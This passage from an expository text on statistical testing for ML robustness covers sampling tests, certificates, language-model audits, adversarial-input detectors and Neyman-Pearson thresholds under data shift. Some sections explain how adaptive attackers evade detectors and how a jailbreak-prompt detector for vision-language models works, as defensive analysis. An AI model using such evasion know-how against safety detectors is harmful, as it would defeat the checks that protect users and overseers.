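Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a test of this kind. Their ε is the tolerated share of failures, which we can call κ to avoid confusion with the perturbation budget. They draw points uniformly from the region around an input and test

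H0: the failure rate is below κ, against H1: the failure rate is κ or more.

Since H0 means "robust", the dangerous error is Type II, accepting a model that isn't robust. Huang and colleagues therefore aim to control its probability, β, strictly. A model passes only if its share of correct answers exceeds 1 - κ by a safety margin. They control Type I error less strictly, counting a rejection as an error only if the model's failure rate is well below κ.

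The printed formulas use the variance κ(1 - κ) instead of the standard deviation √(κ(1 - κ)), which makes the margin too small. With κ = 0.001 and β = 0.001, they require 8,991 trials and let a model pass with up to eight failures. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would then pass about 46% of the time, rather than the intended 0.1%. If the software follows these formulas, eight failures still support the weaker claim that the failure rate is below 0.24%, at the intended error probability.

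That correction hardly affects their main finding. For a small network on CIFAR-10, 70% of the regions passed the test with κ = 0.001 when every colour value could change by up to 18.49 of the 255 brightness steps. Huang and colleagues note that attacks on popular networks succeed for almost all CIFAR-10 images even when each value can change by at most 8 steps. Random changes can therefore be nearly harmless in regions that contain adversarial examples.

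The running example shows this in one dimension. A random shift between -0.5 and 0.5 moves a score of 0.495 across the cutoff at 0 only 0.5% of the time, but an adversary can always choose a shift that does. In high dimensions the difference is much greater, because a random change has only a small component in any particular direction. Suppose a 224 × 224 colour photograph lies at a distance of 1 from a flat decision boundary. A random change of length 50 typically moves it only about 0.13 towards or away from the boundary, and has about a 4 in 10¹⁵ chance of crossing it. An adversary can cross it with a change only slightly longer than 1.

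Random trials can rule out adversarial examples for a smoothed classifier only because the Neyman-Pearson lemma limits how fast the majority vote can change as the input moves. The base classifier's answer on a single input has no such limit.

### What does a failed attack show?

An attack can be treated as a test of the null hypothesis H0 that no change within the budget causes an error on a given input. If the attack finds such a change, and the correct label is still the same, H0 is certainly false, so the Type I error rate is zero. If the attack finds nothing, how strongly this supports H0 depends on the attack's power, which is the probability that it finds an adversarial example when one exists.

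An attack's power, the share of vulnerable inputs for which it finds an adversarial example, is usually unknown. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of test inputs, so that the measured robust accuracy is 60%. The true share of vulnerable inputs is 50% if the attack's power is 80%, but 80% if its power is only 50%. Running the same attack on more inputs gives a more precise estimate of its success rate but doesn't reveal its power.

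The history of defences suggests that this power has often been low. Cohen and colleagues recount that many heuristic defences seemed to withstand known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. The attacks in the original evaluations had missed adversarial examples that already existed. This record does not establish the power of any current attack, partly because researchers may prefer to attack defences that look weak. However, it is a good reason not to treat a failed attack as strong evidence of robustness, especially if nobody adapted the attack to the defence.

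The goal of formal verification is to prove that no adversarial example exists. Exact methods determine whether one exists for a given input and budget, while conservative methods either prove robustness or give no verdict. Both can be slow. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10, a conservative verifier took an average of 2,971 seconds per input, whereas their random test with κ = 0.0001 took 40 seconds. The random test is not a substitute for the verifier, despite its speed, because the two are designed for different questions.

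*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines the two approaches. It estimates the range of values inside the network by sampling, which gives much tighter bounds than worst-case calculation, but the proof holds only at a stated confidence level. The method relies on statistical tolerance limits, which are closely related to the count of 299. With 95% confidence, the largest of 299 random outputs is at least as high as 99% of all outputs. A claim about every output also needs an assumption about how extreme the remaining 1% can be, and adversarial examples are most likely to be there.

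### Many certificates at once

With α = 0.001, a single smoothing certificate is false with probability at most 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues ran the procedure on 500 ImageNet photographs. The probability that at least one of 500 independent certificates is false can be as high as

1 - 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%.

False certificates have little effect when people use the certificates to compute an average over 500 photographs, because the expected number of false ones is at most 0.5. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction to certified accuracy for these errors. By their formula, a measured accuracy of 49% supports a true accuracy of at least 48.4% on the same photographs, with 95% confidence. The choice of photographs adds more uncertainty. If the 500 are a random sample, the accuracy for all such photographs could easily be four percentage points higher or lower.

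If people rely on every individual certificate, the defender can divide α by 500, which keeps the probability that any certificate is false to at most 0.1%. This lowers the cap for 100,000 unanimous copies only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

An auditor who searches for weaknesses with twenty independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the model has no weakness. An auditor who reports only the most striking result therefore has to correct for all twenty tests.

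### Auditing language models

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a different answer to a changed prompt may be due to chance. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test the null hypothesis (H0) that changing the prompt has no effect on the distribution of answers. They sample k answers to each prompt and convert each answer into a vector meant to represent its meaning. They then compare the similarities among answers to the original prompt with the similarities between answers to the two prompts.

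To check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, the test shuffles the 2k answers between the prompts many times and repeats the comparison after each shuffle. Under H0, all these arrangements are equally likely. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling reuses the existing answers, so it needs no further calls to the model.

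In this test, α limits false claims that the model is sensitive to a change. When claiming robustness, the dangerous error is again Type II. Rauba and colleagues caution that failing to reject H0 means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no shift in meaning. A measure of general similarity might miss a changed drug dose. But with a large enough sample, the test may reject H0 over a shift too small to matter, so an auditor should look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

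Other audits estimate how often a model's answers remain correct. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) extends guarantees for single examples to a whole population of examples, under random perturbations. Suppose 450 of 500 randomly chosen examples come with a certificate that at most 1% of perturbations cause a failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the model then withstands a random perturbation of a random example at least 83% of the time. If the individual certificates also come from sampling, the auditor must allow for their errors too.

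Auditors may also want to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) estimates the probability that paraphrasing a question does not make a model's performance worse. To test whether this probability is at most τ, the method multiplies the evidence by 1/τ after every harmless paraphrase and by zero after a harmful one. After t harmless paraphrases in a row, the lower bound at significance level α is α^(1/t), the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound for t successes in t trials. The auditor can therefore check the result after every paraphrase without weakening the bound. However, the evidence stays at zero after a single harmful paraphrase, so further trials cannot improve the bound. The guarantee also covers only one method of generating paraphrases.

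*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) is about audits that follow several streams of data, such as results for different groups of users. An auditor can combine the streams simply by betting on each and averaging the wealth, because the average wealth of several valid bets is itself the wealth of a valid bet. With ten streams and α = 0.05, the average has to reach 20, which means a total of 200. If only one stream shows a problem, its wealth must reach about 200, but if several do, they can reach that total together.

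In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) also let the auditor choose what to test next based on earlier results. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a given share of inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's accuracy is below a required level. H0 is that no failure mode exists. At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the model will get it wrong.

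Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets on 63%. Each error multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If H0 is true, the auditor cannot expect to gain, whichever subgroups they choose. Four errors in a row raise the wealth from 1 to about 22, which is enough to reject H0 at the 5% level. The auditor must draw cases at random within each subgroup, because picking cases known to fail would invalidate the test.

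Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a language-model system that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With a required accuracy of 83%, the system could easily have passed a test of its average accuracy. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories but learned to concentrate on the less accurate ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor who knew the failure mode from the start could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

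Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. In Zhou and colleagues' framework, a model passes when a test rejects a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a fixed number of cases, m. They prove that no test that remains valid under early stopping can reject this hypothesis before the m-th case with power above α. A pass also depends on the quality of the auditor. In their simulations, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed models that had a failure mode. A pass is equivalent to the absence of failure modes only in the limit of large m, and only if the strategy is certain to find any that exist. Even that would not rule out adversarial examples, which may make up far less than 5% of inputs.

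## Can a test tell attacked inputs from clean ones?

A detector examines each input before it reaches the model and is meant to block attacks, whereas an audit examines the model itself. As before, H₀ is that the input is clean, with distribution P₀, and H₁ is that somebody has attacked it, with distribution P₁.

The defender can collect as many samples from P₀ as the system has ordinary users, but the attacker chooses P₁, which causes most of the difficulties with detection.

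### One input or a whole batch?

A detector can test inputs one at a time or in batches. In a batch test, H0 is that all the inputs come from P₀, and the defender compares them with a reference set of clean inputs. Batch tests can be much more powerful than single-input tests, as the running example shows.

Suppose the detector receives only the scores, and the two classes are equally common. The strongest attack on the classifier moves the class means from -1.5 and +1.5 to -1.0 and +1.0, so attacked scores lie closer to 0 on average. A score of 0 is the strongest evidence of an attack, but its density is only 1.87 times as high under attack as without one. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best test of a single score flags scores within 0.19 of 0 and detects 9.3% of attacked inputs.

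Each attacked input gives only weak evidence of the attack, but 50 of them together give enough for a test to detect it about 92% of the time, again with α at 5%. The test uses the average squared score, which the attack lowers from 3.25 to 2.0.

This power does not carry over to single inputs. An alarm about a batch does not show which inputs the attacker altered. If a tenth of the inputs are attacked and the defender discards the whole batch, nine out of ten discarded inputs are clean. The defender also has to wait for the batch to fill, and by then the model may already have classified the first inputs.

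### Kernel tests on batches

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If x and x′ are clean inputs and y and y′ come from the batch's distribution, then

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) - 2 × average of k(x, y).

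The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and, with a suitable kernel, positive whenever they differ. The defender estimates it from the two sets of inputs and finds the threshold by resampling, for example by shuffling inputs between the sets, as in Rauba and colleagues' test of language models.

Grosse and colleagues counted a batch size as sufficient if the test rejected H0 in all 200 repetitions. For handwritten digits, 10 attacked images were enough for an attack on a linear classifier and 50 for a one-step attack on a neural network. An attack that changed only about 20 pixels per image required 100 images. Even 500 images were not enough for a decision-tree attack that changed about one pixel per image. Their MMD from the training data was 0.100, no higher than the 0.105 for unaltered test images. The test accepted clean batches about 95% of the time, as intended.

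Grosse and colleagues state that such a test cannot identify individual attacked inputs, so they trained networks with an extra output class for attacked examples. On the digits, these networks caught over 99% of one-step attacks and 84% of attacks that changed few pixels. Their accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

Other researchers then found that the MMD test missed attacks on CIFAR-10. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced this failure and attributed it largely to the kernel, which compared images pixel by pixel. The paper's test, SAMMD, also compares the features that the attacked network computes in its second-to-last layer, and tunes the kernel for power. SAMMD had the highest power of the tests compared, in experiments that mostly used sets of 500 images.

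Gao and colleagues also found that shuffling can give the wrong threshold. Shuffling assumes that inputs are independent, but an attacker may make several attacked versions of one photograph. When the researchers compared sets of such dependent images, the ordinary test's Type I error rate rose above the permitted 5%, and a resampling method designed for dependent data corrected it. Clean inputs can also be dependent, as successive video frames are.

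Sets of 500 are too large for an early warning. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *USAD* that MMD mainly reflects shifts in the average features, whereas attacks often change how widely the features spread. Their test combines two other statistics. One compares the spread of the features in the two sets. The other compares how the features change when random noise is added to each image, because attacked images tend to lie near a decision boundary, where features are less stable. The table gives the test's power on CIFAR-10 at α = 5% when every image in the batch is attacked and the attack changes each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps.

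| Batch size | SAMMD | USAD | USAD against an attacker who knows the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 100% | 82% |
| 20 | 49% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% |

In practice, an attacker may hide a few attacked images among many clean ones. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, USAD raised an alarm this often:

| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
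|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | 4% (no attacked image) | 6% | 7% |

When 1% of the images are attacked, even in batches of 1,000 images, the alarm rate is barely above the 5% expected for clean batches. One likely reason is that the reference set contained only 100 clean images, so its sampling error did not shrink as the batch grew.

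Rejecting H0 means only that the batch differs from the reference set. When Zhou, Tian and colleagues applied the two statistics to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of unaltered photographs, the false-positive rates rose to 7.8% and 9.8%.

### A limit on every detector

The earlier bound on the sum of the two errors, α + β ≥ 1 - TV, applies to every detector, with TV now measured between clean and attacked inputs. In terms of the true-positive rate, it becomes

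true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of attacks.

The limit also bounds the AUC. The ROC curve has to stay below the line α + TV until that line reaches 1, at α = 1 - TV. The area under this ceiling is

(1 - TV)²/2 + TV(1 - TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV - TV²/2.

At TV = 0.5 the bound is 0.875. A detector can reach it if half the attacked inputs lie where clean inputs never occur, half the clean inputs lie where attacked ones never occur, and the rest are indistinguishable. At a false-positive rate of zero, this detector still misses half the attacks, although 0.875 may look like a good score.

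For many pairs of distributions, even the best detector has a true-positive rate below the limit of α + TV at some false-positive rates α. Its ROC curve is concave and must touch that limit somewhere, so its AUC is at least 1/2 + TV/2, which is 0.75 when TV is 0.5. In the running example, TV between clean and attacked scores is 0.19, so the limit at a false-positive rate of 1% is a true-positive rate of 20%. The best detector catches only 1.9% of attacked inputs at that false-positive rate, because the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.87.

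For a batch of m independent inputs, TV is at most 1 - (1 - TV)^m, where the TV in the formula is that of a single input. If an attacker alters each input with probability 1%, the TV for a single input is at most 0.01, and for a batch of 50 it is at most 0.39. At α = 5%, no test on batches of 50 can have a power above 45%. For 1,000 inputs the limit on power is practically 100%, so this limit does not explain why USAD performed poorly there.

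### What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

The main objection to detectors is that the attacker can choose P₁, the distribution of attacked inputs, after studying them. A high ROC curve against a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't show how a detector performs in the worst case. Researchers tested many detectors only on attackers who were unaware of them, and many of these detectors later failed.

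In the USAD experiments, detection power depended heavily on the attack. The statistic that measures the spread of features detected every batch of 10 when attackers ignored the detector, but only 19% of these batches when the attacker also tried to keep the statistic small. The combined test did better, with a power of 82% for batches of 10 and 100% for batches of 50. Zhou, Tian and colleagues also tried an attack that looked for the smallest Euclidean change that would fool both the classifier and the detector. The combined test detected only 45% of batches of 50 under this attack. A recent detector for single images caught none under the same kind of attack. A test's worst-case power is at most the lowest value measured.

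The detection rate can also be the wrong thing to measure. The detector that flags scores within 0.19 of 0 catches no altered inputs if the attacker knows the rule and alters only inputs that the budget of 0.5 can move past the flagged band and onto the wrong side. Yet the attacker succeeds with only 11.7% of inputs, compared with 15.9% without the detector, because the band makes the necessary move longer. A better measure is how often an attack leads to a wrong answer without an alarm.

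A defender who knows which attacks are possible can account for the attacker's choice by using a minimax rule or the equilibrium of a game. But for images, nobody can list the distributions an attacker could produce.

### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much more robust a detector can be than a classifier. A detector here is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the clean input counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

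The theorem states that any detector can be turned into a classifier without a reject option that is robust at distance ε/2 on every input where the detector was robust at ε. Given a possibly altered input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search for any input w within ε/2 of z that it does not reject, and return the label of w.
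3. If there is no such w, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that z lies within ε/2 of a clean input x on which the detector is robust. The search always finds a point, because x is itself within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any point w that the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector must therefore reject w or label it correctly, and since it accepts w, the label is correct.

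The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of one it labels differently. Suppose this detector accepts an altered input z within ε of x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so it must have both the same label as z and the correct label of x, which means z is labelled correctly.

In the running example, a detector that rejects scores within 0.25 of 0 and otherwise decides by the sign rejects 6.6% of clean inputs and mislabels 4.0%. On the remaining 89.4%, no change of up to 0.5 can produce a wrong label without a rejection. The detector's error under Tramèr's definition is therefore 10.6%, which equals the lowest error of any classifier at a budget of 0.25. The theorem implies that no other detector can do better at 0.5. Applying the three steps to this detector gives back the classifier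 with its cutoff at 0. For instance, the detector rejects a score of 0.1, but the only accepted scores within 0.25 of it lie between 0.25 and 0.35, so the classifier chooses class +1.

For a neural network, the search in the second step is a hard optimisation problem, and the resulting classifier may be far too slow to use, but building it requires no further training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and that researchers should therefore be as surprised by a claim of very robust detection as by a matching claim of robust classification.

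### Checking published detectors

Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. Where the papers gave only separate error rates, he added the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error to get an upper limit on the total error. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% at an ℓ₂ budget of 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half that budget. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at the smaller budget. He could not use papers that reported only an AUC.

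For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier well beyond the best one then available.

| CIFAR-10 detector | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 2.9 (ℓ₂) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

The third detector is one of the two whose claimed results did not exceed the state of the art. None of the 12 papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, so the simplest explanation for their results is that the detectors were tested against attacks that were too weak. The reduction does not prove this for any particular detector, since the implied classifier might exist.

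Certified defences make a better comparison because their robustness is proven. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 brightness steps, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8. When the allowed changes were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts, but Tramèr cautions that they support it less strongly than they appear to, because unlimited computing time could help certified methods a great deal.

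Nobody knows whether slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones trained on the same data. The proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. A sticker placed in a picture is usually measured by its number of adjacent pixels, which does not satisfy it. The theorem also does not cover batch tests, because their decision about an input depends on the other inputs.

### When is rejection useful?

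A factor of two in the budget is still useful. In the running example with a budget of 0.5, the option to reject lowers the error from 15.9% to 10.6%. Achieving this robustness may also take less computation with a detector, since the certified detector in Tramèr's comparison runs efficiently, while a detector built from a robust classifier needs a slow search.

Rejecting an input makes sense if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, for example when a doctor can look at a scan the system rejects. On clean inputs in the example, the rejection band lowers the share of wrong answers from 6.7% to 4.0% and leaves 6.6% of inputs unanswered. Without any attacks, this is worthwhile if a rejection is less than about 40% as bad as an error.

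However, an attacker may want inputs to be rejected. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can push 22.7% of inputs into the rejection band or beyond it, and the system answers none of these correctly. Without the option to reject, it would get only 15.9% wrong. Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an altered input as a success for the defender, but if nobody is available to handle the rejected inputs, an attacker can use the detector to shut down the service.

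*Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives an argument for rejection that does not depend on attacks. It treats the decision to reject as a test between "the classifier's prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong". By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score for this test is the ratio of the input densities under the two hypotheses, and the method has to approximate that ratio. The ratio's optimality does not extend to adversarial inputs, because an attacker can change the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

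Detection can also make attacks less effective. When Gao and colleagues generated images to fool both the network and a fixed version of their test, only 61% of them fooled the network, compared with 100% when the images only had to fool the network. A defender can respond to alarms as well. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others. If an attacker makes ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. If the defender blocks the attacker at the first alarm, that chance falls to 10%, provided the attacker cannot open another account.

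Zhou, Tian and colleagues propose using batch tests in a similar way. After an alarm, the operator could slow down a suspicious source, switch on more resource-intensive defences or ask a person to look at the traffic. They regard their test as a complement to detectors for single inputs.

### How many alarms are real?

The share of alarms that are real attacks depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%, and one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real attacks.

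In general, if π₁ is the share of attacked inputs,

share of real alarms = π₁ × TPR / (π₁ × TPR + (1 - π₁) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Improving the detection rate hardly helps here. Even a detector that caught every attack would raise the share of real alarms only to 9%. To make half of the alarms real at a detection rate of 90%, the defender has to lower the false-positive rate to 0.09%.

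An alarm with an 8% chance of being real can still be useful, since that chance is about 80 times the original rate of one in a thousand. Running a second, slower check on the roughly 1% of traffic that is flagged may be practical, but blocking every flagged user usually is not. The score in the running example would be nearly worthless for this purpose because its likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.87. Even the most suspicious value would raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to just under 0.2%.

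Batch tests have the same problem. A significance level of 5% is common in research, but an operator who tests 1,000 clean batches a day at this level gets about 50 false alarms. If one batch in 100 contains an attack and the test catches all of them, only 17% of alarms come from attacks.

The base rate is also less stable than in medicine, where a disease's frequency does not depend on the test. If half of the inputs were malicious during an attack, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Attackers who know this may prefer to send a few attacks at a time.

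### Detectors of harmful prompts

Language models face a related problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training would normally prevent. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) presents a detector for models that accept text and images, and justifies the detector with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. H0 is that the prompt is benign, and H1 is that it is malicious.

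The detector reads the model's internal state just before the model starts to answer. A small trained network reduces this state from thousands of numbers to 256. One version of the detector then describes each training dataset by a Gaussian distribution and calculates

score = D_b - D_m,

where D_b is the distance from the prompt to the nearest benign dataset and D_m the distance to the nearest malicious one, both measured in units of the dataset's own spread. A high score means that the prompt resembles malicious examples more than benign ones. The paper describes this score as an approximation to the log-likelihood ratio.

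The approximation is easiest to check with one benign and one malicious Gaussian of the same shape. The log-likelihood ratio is then (D_b² - D_m²)/2, and the score is D_b - D_m, which is the ratio multiplied by 2/(D_b + D_m). The score has the same sign as the ratio but gives less weight to prompts far from both groups, so it does not always rank prompts in the same order and is not the optimal test from the lemma. In one dimension, it rises linearly between the two means and is constant beyond them, much like Huber's clipped ratio. Limiting the score in this way may be an advantage for unfamiliar prompts.

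More basically, neither hypothesis is a fixed distribution. "Benign" and "malicious" each stand for a pool of several datasets, and adding or removing a dataset changes the likelihood ratio. The method is meant to detect kinds of attack that are missing from the training data, so H1 in use differs from the H1 the detector learned. The Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees optimality only for the two pools, and only if the detector knows their densities. The method also chooses the threshold that maximises a combination of balanced accuracy and the F1 score on held-out training data, rather than fixing a false-positive rate as the Neyman-Pearson approach does. F1 depends on how many of those held-out prompts are malicious.

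A detector that learns only the benign distribution doesn't require H1 to be specified, but it can mistake any unfamiliar prompt for an attack. In one experiment, a simple detector trained on only 414 benign examples reached an AUC of 0.994. The benign test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples and the jailbreaks came from three other collections, so the detector may have been detecting which collection a prompt came from instead of malicious intent. The paper presents the result as a warning about this way of evaluating detectors. Its full method uses pairs of nearly identical benign and malicious prompts to choose which layer of the model to read, so that differences in topic and style do not influence the choice.

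Prompts also have no natural perturbation budget. An attacker can rewrite a request completely, so Tramèr's reduction does not apply without a suitable distance between prompts. The total variation limit still applies because it does not require such a distance. For example, a chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question, and a detector that sees only the prompt has to treat them alike.

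## Does a false-positive guarantee survive a change in the data?

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% keeps that rate only while clean inputs follow the distribution its developers used to set the threshold. Even if that distribution never changes, the developers may have had too few examples to set the threshold accurately.

### Setting a threshold from a sample

In Neyman-Pearson classification, the developer trains a classifier whose Type I error stays below a chosen level α with high probability, and whose Type II error is as low as possible. The class that is worse to misclassify is treated as H0, so in cancer diagnosis H0 may be "this patient has cancer".

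Setting a classifier's threshold so that exactly 5% of the null examples in a sample exceed it does not guarantee a true Type I error below 5%, because a threshold estimated from a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a test of this method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true Type I error below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

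Their own method works with any classifier that outputs a score. The developer trains the score on part of the data, holds back n examples of the null class, sorts their scores and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold. Let q be the ideal threshold, which a share α of the null class exceeds. The true Type I error is above α when the k-th smallest score lies below q, which means that at least k of the n scores lie below q. For continuous scores, the probability of this is

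v(k) = the sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) (1 - α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n examples. The developer picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most, say, 5%.

The safest choice is the largest score, k = n, for which v(n) = (1 - α)ⁿ. With α = 5%, v(n) is 5.1% for 58 examples and 4.8% for 59. A 5% limit with 95% confidence therefore needs at least 59 held-out examples of the null class. The same calculation gave the auditor's 299 trials for a 1% limit.

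Rare classes often have fewer examples than this minimum. Tong, Xia and colleagues (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2018) cite a lung-cancer dataset where only 31 of 181 patients have the rarer type. They propose calculating the threshold from a formula that assumes Gaussian classes with a common covariance matrix. This removes the minimum sample size, but the limit then depends on the Gaussian assumption. In another dataset, which Tong and colleagues used to predict state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. If half of those 60 are held back, the lowest limit those 30 examples can guarantee with 95% confidence is 9.5%.

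### What a small shift does

In the running example, let H0 be class -1. With unlimited data, the developer would put the cutoff at 0.145, which gives 5% false positives and 8.8% misses. If the mean of class -1 then rises from -1.5 to -1.0, half a standard deviation towards the cutoff, the false-positive rate becomes

1 - Φ(1.145) = 12.6%.

Stricter limits suffer more in proportion. The same shift raises a rate of 1% to 3.4%, and a rate of 0.1% to 0.48%.

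More examples from the old distribution do not help. The table shows results for the order-statistic method with a 5% limit and 95% confidence.

| Held-out examples | Typical miss rate | Typical false-positive rate before the shift | After the shift | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 23% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 3.9% | 10.3% | nearly 100% |
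| Unlimited | 8.8% | 5% | 12.6% | 100% |

With few examples, the method must use a cautious threshold, which happens to give some protection against the shift. A larger sample brings the threshold closer to the ideal one for the old data and removes that protection. A developer who expects a shift of up to half a standard deviation can instead treat H0 as a neighbourhood of distributions and move the cutoff to 0.645, but the test then misses 19.6% of class +1.

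### Which shifts are harmless?

A false-positive guarantee survives if only the proportions of the two classes change. Each class keeps its own distribution of scores, so a fixed threshold keeps both of its error rates. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, used this fact to classify social-media posts in China, where censors delete an unknown share of the posts on sensitive subjects.

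A classifier trained to minimise its overall error does not have this protection. Suppose censorship leaves a share r₀ of class 0 and r₁ of class 1. The best threshold on the likelihood ratio for the remaining data is then

(r₀π₀) / (r₁π₁)

instead of π₀/π₁, and nobody can recover the original threshold without knowing r₀/r₁. In the running example, deleting 95% of class -1 moves the most accurate cutoff from 0 to -1.0. The share of class -1 that the classifier gets wrong rises from 6.7% to 31%. The cutoff for a 5% limit stays at 0.145.

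Xia and colleagues tested this on 4,579 Sina Weibo posts that contained keywords about strikes. Human readers had marked 774 of them as about real strikes, and these formed the null class, so a Type I error meant missing a strike. They set a 20% limit on the Type I error rate, with 70% confidence, and repeated the experiment 100 times. In one version, strike posts were equally common in the training and test data. In the other, their share of the training data was about half their share of the test data, to imitate censorship. Each cell below gives the result for equal shares first.

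| Method | Missed strikes, ordinary version | Missed strikes, Neyman-Pearson version | Irrelevant posts kept, Neyman-Pearson version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86%, 95% | 19%, 18% | 37%, 41% |
| Random forest | 67%, 78% | 17%, 16% | 46%, 53% |
| Support vector machine | 77%, 87% | 17%, 15% | 77%, 85% |

The limit held on average in both versions, but the simulated censorship removed strike posts at random, as the theorem assumes. Real censors choose which posts to delete, and Xia and colleagues describe officials who issue daily orders about particular topics and words. If censors mostly delete posts with obvious wording, the remaining strike posts are harder to recognise and have a different distribution from the full set of strike posts. A threshold set on the remaining posts then has no guaranteed error rate for the posts people originally wrote.

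### Using old data for a new problem

Sometimes the developer has many examples from an old source and a few from the new target. If the null class has shifted, a classifier that meets the false-positive limit on the source may exceed it on the target. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case. Earlier theory had allowed only the other class to shift. The method first keeps the classifiers that do well on the few target examples. Among these, it selects those with a low Type I error on the source, then uses source examples of the other class to reduce misses. If the remaining classifiers that do well on the source differ from those that do well on the target, it chooses using the target data alone.

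The theorem guarantees a Type I error of at most α plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of target examples of the null class. A source can improve this bound if it is related to the target, and cannot worsen it even if it is unrelated. But the theorem requires the margin to be small compared with α. According to its formulas, limiting the Type I error to 10% with 95% confidence requires more than 20,000 such target examples.

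The experiments predicted heavy rain at one location using data from another, with only 40 target examples per class. When the source data were informative, the method's Type I error stayed close to the 10% limit, while the error of classifiers trained on target data alone exceeded the limit by more. These results, from ten trials per setting, are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover samples of this size.

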